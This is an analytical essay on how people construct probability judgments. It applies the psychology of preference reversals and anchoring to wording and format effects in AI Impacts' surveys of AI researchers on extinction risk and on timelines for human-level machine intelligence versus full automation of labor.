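Three studies in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* found that people can have trouble saying whether an experience is good or bad at all, even after trying a sample of it.

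### Preferences that people discover

In 1996 Plott, who had failed to make the reversals go away in 1979, proposed a different explanation, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences, but their first answers in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and don't reflect those preferences well. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they discover what they want, and their choices become consistent.

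Some evidence supports him. Slovic acknowledges that two groups of researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One group later published its results in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996). Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that reversals became less frequent. In their own experiment with real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven participants who had contradicted themselves. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how an experimenter could use their inconsistency to take their money. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they really felt.

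Consistency is not enough to confirm Plott's hypothesis, because people who are penalized for contradicting themselves learn to avoid it whether or not they have a stable preference. A better test is whether people who begin from different numbers reach the same value. Ariely and colleagues ran such a test by auctioning the chance to be paid for listening to the noise, in groups of six to eight people. Bids within each group became more alike over nine rounds, so people learned from each other. But groups that had started from a high number did not move toward those that had started from a low one, which shows that the values they learned were arbitrary.

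Plott's conditions are mostly missing for questions about extinction. Respondents can practice giving probabilities, and forecasters with long records on other topics have done so, but they can't get feedback on this question or be penalized for a wrong answer. Even if practice does produce stable probabilities for extinction, most survey respondents have probably not had enough of it. Plott would therefore expect a wording effect among people answering for the first time, and so would Slovic, so finding one doesn't favor either view.

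### Is there anything in there?

In the 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme positions. One is that people have a ready answer to any question about their values, so a researcher only has to ask clearly. The other is that they have ready answers only to familiar questions and must work out the rest from a few basic values. He allowed for positions in between, in which people have stable but incomplete views. People are more likely to have a formed view on a topic if they have faced it often, experienced the consequences and talked about it with others.

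Respondents have no experience of extinction, but they may have formed views from public discussion of it, which has become much more common. A reasonable guess is that many AI researchers have relevant basic beliefs, such as about how hard it is to control complex software or how quickly AI is improving, but have to derive the probability from them when asked.

If people have to derive an answer, they can misuse the response scale. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who answer 50% to a probability question are using "fifty-fifty" loosely to mean they have no idea, not that the event is as likely as not. In a survey on extinction risk, such an answer may be closer to a nonattitude, but an analyst would count it as a very high estimate because it looks the same in the data as a 50% from a worried researcher.

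### Judgments from a few mental samples

Some psychologists have built models of how a person could have a stable belief and still give a different number each time. In the Bayesian sampler, which Jianqiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020, a person judges how likely an event is by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting those in which it happens. Because a few cases are weak evidence, she moves her answer toward the middle of the scale, as though she had also seen a few extra cases on each side.

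Suppose that she brings *N* cases to mind, that the event happens in *S* of them, and that she adds *β* extra cases on each side. Her answer is

(*S* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

If the event has probability *p* of appearing in any one case, then *S* is on average *pN*, and her expected answer is

*p* × *N*/(*N* + 2*β*) + *β*/(*N* + 2*β*).

Here *p* is her underlying belief, which stays fixed. Suppose *p* is 5%, and she imagines ten futures and adds one extra case on each side, so *N* is 10 and *β* is 1. Her answer depends on how many of the ten futures contain a catastrophe.

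| Imagined futures with a catastrophe | Her answer | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 60% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% |
| 3 or more | 33.3% or more | 1% |

Her expected answer is 0.05 × 10/12 + 1/12, or 12.5%, well above her underlying belief. If someone asked her again after she had forgotten her first answer, she would give a different number more than half the time, even though her belief had not changed.

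A small change can double a median in this model too. Suppose everyone in a large group has the same underlying probability, *p*, of 6%. About 54% imagine no catastrophe and answer 8.3%, so that is the median. If a new wording makes catastrophe come to mind slightly more easily, raising *p* to 7%, only 48% answer 8.3% and the median doubles to 16.7%, although the expected answer rises by less than a percentage point.

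On its own, the sampler can explain random variation but not a wording effect. If *N*, *β* and *p* stay the same, the answers of two random subsets of respondents should differ only by chance. Wording can only matter by changing one of these, most plausibly by changing which futures people imagine. Zaller and Feldman similarly thought that questions change which considerations come to mind. The model doesn't predict which words would do this, so someone could use it to explain almost any wording effect after seeing it.

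The idea that people count imagined cases also fits small probabilities badly. If a person adds one case with a catastrophe and one without to her count, she has to imagine 98 futures, none with a catastrophe, to answer 1%, and 248 to answer 0.4%. People who give such low figures are probably using a rule or an argument instead, such as one based on how rarely species like ours have died out.

### From "constructed" to "no belief"

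The sampler example shows that a constructed answer can report a belief. The woman in the example works out a new answer every time, and her answers vary a good deal, but she has a definite belief that explains all of them.

The model cannot show that real people resemble her, because it assumes an underlying probability. A person with no view might imagine whatever futures the question described, and the same formula would describe her answers even though her *p* came from the questionnaire. Asking the same person many times, with long gaps and different wordings, and averaging her answers to each wording could distinguish the two cases. If she has a stable belief, the averages should be close to each other for most wordings, but if the question supplies her belief, each wording should have its own average.

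Some evidence from factual questions suggests that people draw on real knowledge each time they answer. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in 2008 that when people guessed the same facts twice, the average of their two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later, presumably because people had forgotten the first. This is what one would expect if each guess is a noisy sample of what a person knows. Nobody can run the same test on estimates of extinction risk, because there is no correct figure to compare the averages with.

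If people answer by sampling imagined futures, the number they imagine also limits how much of their disagreement can be noise. Someone with an underlying probability of 5% who imagines ten futures would answer 50% or more only about six times in 100,000, so a person who imagines ten and answers 50% almost certainly has a different underlying probability. But someone with an underlying probability of 5% who imagines only two futures would answer 50% nearly a tenth of the time. To know how much of the spread among AI researchers is real, we would have to know how many futures they imagine, and we can't learn that from one answer per person.

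### Beliefs have something to be wrong about

Experiments on prices differ from extinction surveys. Only a student's wants can determine what a keyboard is worth to her, and if they don't fix a price, there is no correct price for her to find. Slovic's umpire may be right about preferences. But AI will or won't kill everyone regardless of the probability people state, and evidence bears on how strongly they should expect it.

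The difference between preferences and probabilities matters most when people disagree. Two students who offer $16 and $56 for a keyboard don't contradict each other, but two researchers who see the same evidence and answer 1% and 50% can't both be judging it correctly. Even if both researchers constructed their numbers on the spot, they can ask each other for reasons, and one may turn out to have overlooked something. The claim that different answers reflect real disagreement is therefore easier to defend for probabilities than for prices.

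People still construct their answers when there is a fact to get right. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked people whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than a given number of miles, and then asked for its length. The median estimate was 300 miles after a starting number of 70, and 1,500 after a starting number of 2,000. The river is about 2,320 miles long. These effects have held up better for factual questions than for prices. A replication across 36 samples found larger effects than the original study, while attempts to repeat the price experiments gave mixed results. People seem no less sensitive to an irrelevant number when a question has a right answer, and the comparison with prices may even understate how much such numbers affect factual estimates.

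Someone who has looked up the length of the Mississippi will ignore the starting number. Nobody can check in advance whether AI will cause extinction, so respondents have to rely on arguments and indirect evidence, such as how current systems behave and how well people have controlled earlier technologies. These give a reason to prefer some probabilities to others, but they might not be enough to choose between 5% and 10%.

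Asking people to bet instead of asking for a number may not avoid the problem, even though a bet shows what someone is willing to act on. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned in 1971 that any attempt to infer a person's probabilities from bids or choices "should be regarded with suspicion", because the inferred figure was likely to change with the method. Bets on extinction have the further problem that nobody could collect if it happened.

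People therefore build probabilities when asked, much as they build preferences, but with probabilities there is still something to be right about. A student who learns that her price for a keyboard came from her social security number can only ask herself again how much she wants it, but a researcher who realizes that her 10% came from a headline can go back to the evidence and may find that it supports a different number.

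## Three wordings of the extinction question put to AI researchers

In 2023, AI Impacts put three versions of the extinction question to AI researchers. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differed only in the cause and the time limit. The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the loss-of-control version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version, which was new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. In 2022, AI Impacts had divided respondents at random between the other two.

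The question that had nearly everyone divide 100% among five outcomes was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It labeled the worst outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Question | 2022 | 2023 | Answered 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
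| General: "future AI advances" | 149 people, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 people, median 5%, mean 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 people, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 people, median 10%, mean 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year: "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 655 people, median 5%, mean 14.4% | 41% |
| Five outcomes: "extremely bad" | 559 people, median 5%, mean 14% | 2,704 people, median 5%, mean 9% | 38% |

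In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the figures for the three extinction questions as the shares of respondents who answered more than 10%. They must be the shares who answered 10% or more, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

Grace and colleagues wanted to use the three extinction questions to find out how much different scenarios worry researchers, what researchers expect to happen, and how much the wording affects their answers. The results are harder to interpret because the questions differ in content as well as wording.

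### Small next to the disagreement

If the spread of answers reflects real disagreement, the differences between versions should be small compared with the differences between people, and they are. Switching from the general version to the loss-of-control version raised the mean by 3.2 percentage points. The largest gap in means, between the loss-of-control and hundred-year versions, was 5 points.

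Answers to a single version varied much more than that. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports from the raw data that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The 3.2-point gap is about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and the 5-point gap is about 0.2. Two randomly chosen researchers who read the same general question would typically differ by more than 30 points (23 times the square root of two), about ten times the effect of the wording change on the average.

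Knowing which version each researcher had read would explain almost nothing about why one answered 2% and another 40%. The remaining explanations include what they know and expect, how they use numbers, and chance.

### How much of the variation the wording explains

We can put a figure on "almost nothing" by calculating how much of the variation in the answers is explained by which version each person read. The simplest way is to score each answer 1 if it was 10% or more and 0 if it was less.

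In 2023, about 621 of 1,321 people (47%) answered 10% or more to one wording, about 340 of 661 (51.4%) to another, and about 270 of 655 (41.2%) to the third. Altogether, about 1,231 of 2,637 people (46.7%) answered 10% or more.

The second step is to calculate the total variation, which is the average squared distance between people's scores and the overall share of yeses. For scores of 0 and 1, it equals that share times the share of noes, or 0.467 × 0.533 = 0.249.

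The third step is to calculate how much of that variation lies between the versions. For each version, we square the difference between its share and the overall share, then multiply by the number of people who read that version.

| Version | People | Share answering 10% or more | Distance from overall share | Distance squared × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 0.470 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
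| Loss of control | 661 | 0.514 | 0.047 | 1.47 |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 0.412 | 0.055 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2,637 | 0.467 | | 3.45 |

Dividing 3.45 by 2,637 gives 0.0013, the variation between versions. Dividing that by the total variation, 0.249, gives about 0.005, so the version of the question explains about half of one percent of the variation in who answered 10% or more.

The choice of 10% as the dividing line makes little difference, since the same calculation on the full answers, using the means and standard deviations, gives about 0.6%. The effect is also unlikely to be an accident of who landed in which group. If the versions made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large about one time in a thousand. With 2,637 respondents, AI Impacts could detect a real effect that is tiny compared with the spread of answers.

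### What the other 99.5% is made of

The calculation supports the claim that wording effects are small relative to the spread, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

First, squaring makes most effects look small. Suppose 45% of people answered 10% or more under one wording and 55% did under another. That ten-point difference is large by the standards of survey research, but it would explain only 1% of the variation. In the Cold War experiment on communist reporters, asking a different question first raised support from 37% to 73%. Even that change explains only 13% of the variation, assuming two groups of equal size. A figure of 0.5% is small on any scale, but readers who think of 50% as "a lot" will overestimate how much smaller it is than other wording effects.

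The second problem is more serious. The other 99.5% of the variation in answers may be partly noise. If all 2,637 people had typed random numbers without reading the question, the three groups would still have differed slightly by chance, and the wording would have explained about 0.08% of the variation on average. So if respondents had no beliefs and answered at random, we would expect an even smaller wording effect than AI Impacts found.

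A survey that asks each researcher only once can't separate lasting differences between respondents from noise. Kauk's study put the general question word for word to 241 large language models, five times at every reasoning setting each model offered. In a single run, lasting differences between models and settings accounted for about 54% of the variation in answers, and the rest was noise from one run to the next. These results don't show how steady people's answers are, and the models' answers were much closer together than people's, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

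The number of people the wording affected is unknown. In 2023, 47% of the group given one wording and 51.4% of the group given another answered 10% or more. The wording may have moved only about four people in a hundred across the 10% line, all in the same direction. But people may also have crossed in both directions and cancelled out, so these figures allow for anything from 4 to 98 people in a hundred crossing the line. Comparing two answers from the same person would narrow this range.

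### Answers a coherent group could not give

The case against the real-disagreement reading starts from the direction of the differences rather than their size. Two of the versions ask about only part of what the general version covers. One asks about a catastrophe within a hundred years, and the other asks about a catastrophe that happens because people cannot control advanced AI systems, which would not exist without advances in AI. A coherent person therefore gives the general question an answer at least as high as the other two.

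If every person in a group obeys this rule, the group's mean and median obey it too. The rule also holds between random subsets of the group, apart from sampling error. We can therefore use the rule to identify which differences between the versions could reflect what people believe.

| Comparison | What a coherent group could show | Means in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundred-year against general | The same or lower | 14.4% against 16.2%: possible |
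| Loss of control against general | The same or lower | 19.4% against 16.2%: not possible |
| Loss of control against hundred-year | Either way round | 19.4% against 14.4%: possible |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI, against general | The same or higher, unless AI short of HLMI is the greater danger | 9% against 16.2%: possible only on that exception |

Taken at face value, the hundred-year answers mean that researchers put about nine-tenths of the risk in the next century, which is reasonable for a technology changing this fast. The 1.8-point gap between these answers and those with no time limit may also be due to chance, which would produce a gap that size about one time in ten. Either explanation could account for the gap without a wording effect.

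The loss-of-control answers are the problem, because researchers gave this narrower event a higher probability than the broader one, by a margin that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The gap was in the same direction in 2022, at 4.8 points, but those samples were small, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in twelve.

The 3.2-point difference is also only a minimum for the effect, because AI might cause a catastrophe in ways other than loss of control. For example, people might use it to build weapons. We don't know what share of the total risk researchers attributed to loss of control, but if it was four-fifths, a coherent group with a mean of 16.2% on the general question should have averaged about 13% on this one. The actual answer would then be more than 6 points too high.

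The group's answers could still be coherent if some people misread the question. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can seem to take the inability for granted. A researcher might think there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of AI and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her answer to the intended question is 10%, but if she thinks the question is how bad things would get once control was lost, she answers 50%. If one respondent in ten read it that way and answered 32 points higher as a result, that would produce the whole gap, even if the wording affected nobody else. A wording effect caused by this misunderstanding would not be evidence that the respondents lacked beliefs.

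The other explanation is that people find a specific story easier to believe. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone judges a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it. "Future AI advances" names no mechanism, so respondents have to think of one, while "inability to control" supplies it. If so, some people who read the general question did not think of loss of control, or did not think of it strongly enough. Their answers seem to have been constructed from whatever the question suggested. They probably had not already settled how likely such a catastrophe was, because a person with a settled figure would not need the reminder.

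AI Impacts could easily test which explanation is right by asking another random group for the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI, and then for the probability of catastrophe if they do. Multiplying the two would give a probability of catastrophe through loss of control that clearly doesn't assume control has already been lost. If that figure were lower than the answers to the general question, misreading would be the more likely explanation.

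Neither explanation implies that respondents have no views on the subject, since people commit the conjunction fallacy even about subjects they know well. But on the real-disagreement reading, an answer reports the respondent's view, and some of these answers cannot be reporting the view that the question asked for.

### A worse gap, in the same people

The gap between the five-outcome question and the general extinction question is larger than any gap among the three extinction questions. In 2023, respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction on the general question. 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 47% gave extinction at least that chance on the general question.

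A coherent person should lean the other way. The five-outcome question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which removes the possibility that the technology never arrives. It also described the worst category more loosely, with extinction only as an example. Both changes should push the answer up or leave it alone. The general probability of catastrophe from AI is a weighted average:

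P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI).

A researcher who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, and a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, gets 7.2% from the futures with HLMI. To reach the 16.2% average on the general question, she needs another 9 points from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so she would have to believe that AI causes a catastrophe in 45% of them. Some of this is defensible, because HLMI is a demanding standard and a weaker system might cause a catastrophe first and prevent HLMI from ever arriving. Still, few people can think that AI is five times as dangerous in futures without HLMI as in futures with it.

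The layout of the question is a more plausible cause. A person dividing 100% among five boxes sees the good and neutral outcomes alongside the bad, and has to take any points for extinction from another outcome, while a person filling in a single box can type 50 without doing so. Both questions have a median answer of 5%, and the difference is among the high answers. On the five-box question, only one respondent in ten gave the extremely bad outcome 25% or more. On the general question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19% or more.

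This weakens what looked like a strong point of the real-disagreement reading, which compares wording effects with the spread of answers and treats that spread as a fact about the researchers. High answers contribute most of the spread on the general question, and the five-box layout produced far fewer of them. Part of the gap between researchers who answered 1% and those who answered 50% therefore depends on the form of the question, and so does the spread used to judge wording effects small.

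Grace and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same pair of questions. They note that the medians are close, and suggest that respondents who chose "extremely bad" mostly had in mind extinction or something similarly permanent. The means don't fit that explanation well, because the mean for "extremely bad" was 7 points lower, which should not happen if that category matched extinction or was broader.

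The two kinds of question also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Almost all the questions were identical in the two years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the others. Whether AI researchers seem to have become less worried that year therefore depends on the question. Real disagreement between people can't explain this, because the same population answered both kinds of question.

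On the imprecise-belief reading, someone whose honest range is 5% to 20% could answer 5% when filling in a row of five boxes and 15% when filling in a single box. This reading fits the gap between the answers, but it would fit nearly any gap, because nobody measured the ranges first.

### The 2024 answers

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, compared with 15% the year before. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

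On the general question, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The median had doubled from 5% in a year, so a journalist could report that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled, but the mean had risen by only 2.1 points. Two wordings used in the same month of 2023 produced means 3.2 points apart, and their medians were also 5% and 10%.

Answers cluster at round numbers, so the median doubled between those two wordings when the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%.

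Pooling the three versions gives steadier figures. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the 1,489 people who answered any of them gave an average of 18.2%, with 51% answering 10% or more and 26% answering 25% or more. Pooling the 2023 groups, weighted by size, gives an average of 16.6%, with 47% answering 10% or more. Researchers in the 2024 sample were slightly more worried, but their response rate was lower, so the change could partly reflect who chose to reply. The wording is unlikely to explain the increase, because AI Impacts used the same general question in both years.

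Pooling the three versions hides the wording effect. In 2023, the pooled average was within half a point of the average for the general question, even though the other two versions differed by 5 points, because one lay above the general question and the other below it. The pooled and general averages were almost identical in 2024, but that doesn't show that the wording didn't matter that year.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that in 2024 a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and three-quarters at 25% or less, while the remaining answers went as high as 100%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The researchers did give very different answers, but like the 2023 figures, these come from one answer each, so they can't show how much the researchers would still differ if asked again.

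### Whether a doubling is small

A move from 5% to 10% is minor in percentage points, given that the answers of the middle 90% of researchers span 70 points. But it is also a doubling, and for many purposes the ratio is what matters. A government that weighs a threat by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do will count the threat as twice as serious at 10%, however widely the experts' answers vary. Similarly, an engineer would not call a change from one failure in a million flights to one in ten thousand small just because both rates are below a tenth of a percent.

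If we measure the wording effect in ratios, we have to measure the disagreement among researchers in ratios too. In 2024 their lower quartile was 1% and their upper quartile was 25%, a gap of between four and five doublings. The two wordings' medians differ by one doubling, about a fifth of that gap. The wording effect therefore looks larger on this scale than on the first, but it is still small next to the disagreement.

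Comparing medians probably exaggerates the effect of the wording too. If the loss-of-control wording had led every researcher to double her answer, the mean would have nearly doubled. It rose by only a fifth, from 16.2% to 19.4%, and the share who answered 10% or more rose by four points. So the typical respondent's answer can't have come close to doubling unless other people's answers fell.

Ratios are also hard to use when some answers are zero. At least one in twenty researchers answered 0% to the general question, and no number of halvings takes 5% to zero. An analyst using ratios has to replace the zeros with a small number, and choosing 0.0001% instead of 0.1% makes the spread look wider. A person who types 0 might mean that extinction is impossible, or might be rounding down from less than half a percent. Respondents were not asked which they meant, and the size of the disagreement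 among the least worried researchers depends on the answer.

The scale objection weakens the real-disagreement reading most here. Typed percentages bunch at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50, and a respondent who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand has no convenient number to give. The percentage format may therefore hide disagreement at the bottom of the scale. It may also pull people who have no idea up to 1% or 5%, because those are the smallest numbers that feel like an answer.

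The scale objection does not help the no-belief reading, however. People with firm views can produce a large ratio between two wordings by misreading a phrase, and people who answer at random can produce a small one. The objection does show that a wording effect can be small compared with the disagreement among researchers and still matter. In the 2023 data, the differences between these three wordings were small compared with that disagreement on either scale. The data don't show that the differences were too small to matter, because asking about "human inability to control" instead of "future AI advances" raised the headline figure from 5% to 10%.

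## Tasks or occupations: a wording gap of decades in AI forecasts

The three extinction wordings moved the average answer by a few percentage points. In the same 2023 survey, two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced dates 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues asked one random group about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires the same for every occupation. They told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

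A nurse's job consists of tasks, such as giving injections, noticing that a patient looks worse and deciding whom to see next. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do her whole job and everyone else's. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and could arrive slightly earlier if no job requires the last tasks that machines master. Researchers have predicted the opposite order in every survey.

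| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2138 (122 years away) | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) | 56 years | 4.1 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues, who also give 2136 in one place for the 2016 FAOL date. The original report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put FAOL 122 years away.

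The gap has narrowed in years since 2022, but the ratio between the two expected waits has barely changed. Both waits fell by a little over a third between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although different people answered the two questions. In the price experiments, an irrelevant number shifted what students would pay, but their comparisons between products stayed orderly. Similarly, the length of the expected wait depends heavily on the question, but its proportional change between surveys hardly does.

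### How three answers become one date

Each respondent in the survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, not a single date. In 2023, among respondents who were given the probabilities for HLMI and asked for the years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data.

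Grace and colleagues first removed impossible answers, such as those from about 200 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. The curve starts at zero today and rises toward 100%. One number sets its shape and another stretches or compresses it in time. They chose the pair that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. For the median answers above, a shape of 1.5 and a time scale of 17 years fit well, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

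A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through every point, the combined forecast barely changed.

Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves year by year and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Averaging the years instead would have failed because a few people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, so the mean of the raw answers for a 50% chance of FAOL is 784,000 years.

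The average can reach 50% for a year even if no respondent gives a 50% chance by that year. If half of a group gives a 95% chance by 2100 and the other half gives 5%, the average is 50%. The FAOL answers look somewhat like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found big clusters of respondents near zero and near certainty. The 2116 date is roughly when those who think full automation will have happened balance those who think it won't, so it would be misleading to say that AI researchers expect full automation in that year.

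### Naming the year or naming the probability

AI Impacts also varied how it asked for forecasts. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years. The other half were given years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities.

Both formats should reveal the same belief. A researcher who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. But in 2023, respondents asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The difference went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats.

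This effect is smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it is harder to explain away because the event, definition and instructions were the same. The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other showed a similar inconsistency. The effect may arise because someone who has to name a year for 90% must accept that the event will become nearly certain, while someone who sees a list of years can give all of them low probabilities.

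The pattern extends beyond HLMI. When respondents were given a year and asked for a probability, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043. When they were given a probability and asked for a year, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, tested whether personal characteristics or survey features predicted when people expected human-level machine intelligence. In the model that included both, question framing was the only significant predictor.

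The format does not matter this much on every subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will be able to feel and perceive. After fitting curves to the answers, it found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecast. The researchers' raw answers did differ for later dates. Those asked for the probability by 2100 gave a median of 70%, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100. People who supplied years could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues think this may have made those forecasts too early.

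### Why the occupations answer is so late

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. According to Portfolio, the report on the 2024 survey still calls the cause unclear.

The two groups may have imagined different events. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested, based on their experience testing the questions, that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They also thought that people might take FAOL to mean that machines have taken over the jobs, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

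Doubt that robots could do manual work explains the late dates less well. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. People who doubted robots' manual abilities would more likely have named plumbers or electricians.

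Having to name that last occupation may explain much of the gap. Respondents asked about FAOL first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then named the occupation they expected to be automated last and estimated a date for it. FAOL can't come before the last occupation becomes automatable, so that date set a minimum for their next answer. Respondents asked about HLMI didn't get these earlier questions. Suppose a researcher thinks machines will handle most work within 20 years but won't match the best mathematicians for 70. If she pictures typical tasks when she reads about HLMI, she may answer 20, but after naming mathematics as the last occupation she will answer 70. Both questions cover all human work, so her beliefs imply 70 for both.

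The 2023 forecasts suggest that people who answered about HLMI were not thinking of the hardest cases. In Grace and colleagues' chart, the date for HLMI comes before the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers and for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, even though the "every task" in HLMI's definition includes all of these.

The instructions also differed. Only the people who answered about HLMI read that they should assume "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The others were free to allow for wars or collapses. We can estimate how much disruption they would have to expect for this to explain the gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original curves, HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, and FAOL reaches 50% in the same year. If the two are the same event, and a disruption would prevent it permanently, then

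50% = 80% × P(no disruption by 2110).

The chance of no disruption by 2110 would have to be 62.5%, leaving a 37.5% chance of disruption, which a pessimist might accept. But in 2051 the curves are at just over 50% and at 20%, which would require a chance of disruption of about 60% by then. The chance that a disruption has already happened can't fall from 60% in 2051 to 37.5% in 2110. Disruptions that only delay progress would fit the curves better, but the instruction probably explains only part of the gap.

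AI Impacts could separate these explanations by mixing the two sets of questions. It could ask some HLMI respondents to first date the four occupations and name the one they expect to be automated last. If their HLMI dates then moved close to the FAOL dates, most of the gap would come from thinking about the hardest case. Giving some FAOL respondents the instruction about disruption would measure that instruction's effect.

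### Keeping one answer and discarding the other

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the two dates make no sense together, since machines can't outperform people at every task in 2047 and then take until 2116 to be able to do every job. He would mostly use 2047 as the researchers' view, because they are probably thinking much more clearly when they answer about tasks. He would treat 2116 as "not meaningful", except for comparison with answers to similar wordings in other years.

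He is right that the two dates conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. He also gives little evidence that respondents think more clearly about the tasks question. They had considered five occupations before they reached the FAOL question, but had no similar preparation for the HLMI question. If preparation makes people think more clearly, that favors the later FAOL date.

Agreement with other forecasts may be only weak support for keeping 2047. Grace and colleagues list several forecasts based on human judgment, with medians between 2031 and 2060, much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. They also asked researchers how far AI had come toward human level in their own specialty, and extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 years. But many of the outside forecasts are about artificial general intelligence or "transformative" AI, which need not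 mean that machines can do every task, and progress in one specialty is little evidence of when the last one will be finished. These forecasts may agree with the HLMI answers because the people making them were not prompted to think about the hardest case.

Progress in AI since 2023 is a stronger reason. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, so 2047 may well prove closer to the truth than 2116. But Mowshowitz's claim is about what researchers think, and later events can't show that the people who answered 2116 actually agreed with those who answered 2047.

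The answer formats raise the same difficulty. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that it was unclear whether an earlier survey got more accurate forecasts by fixing the years or by fixing the probabilities. The 2047 date that Mowshowitz would keep is already a compromise between two answers that differ by a factor of two.

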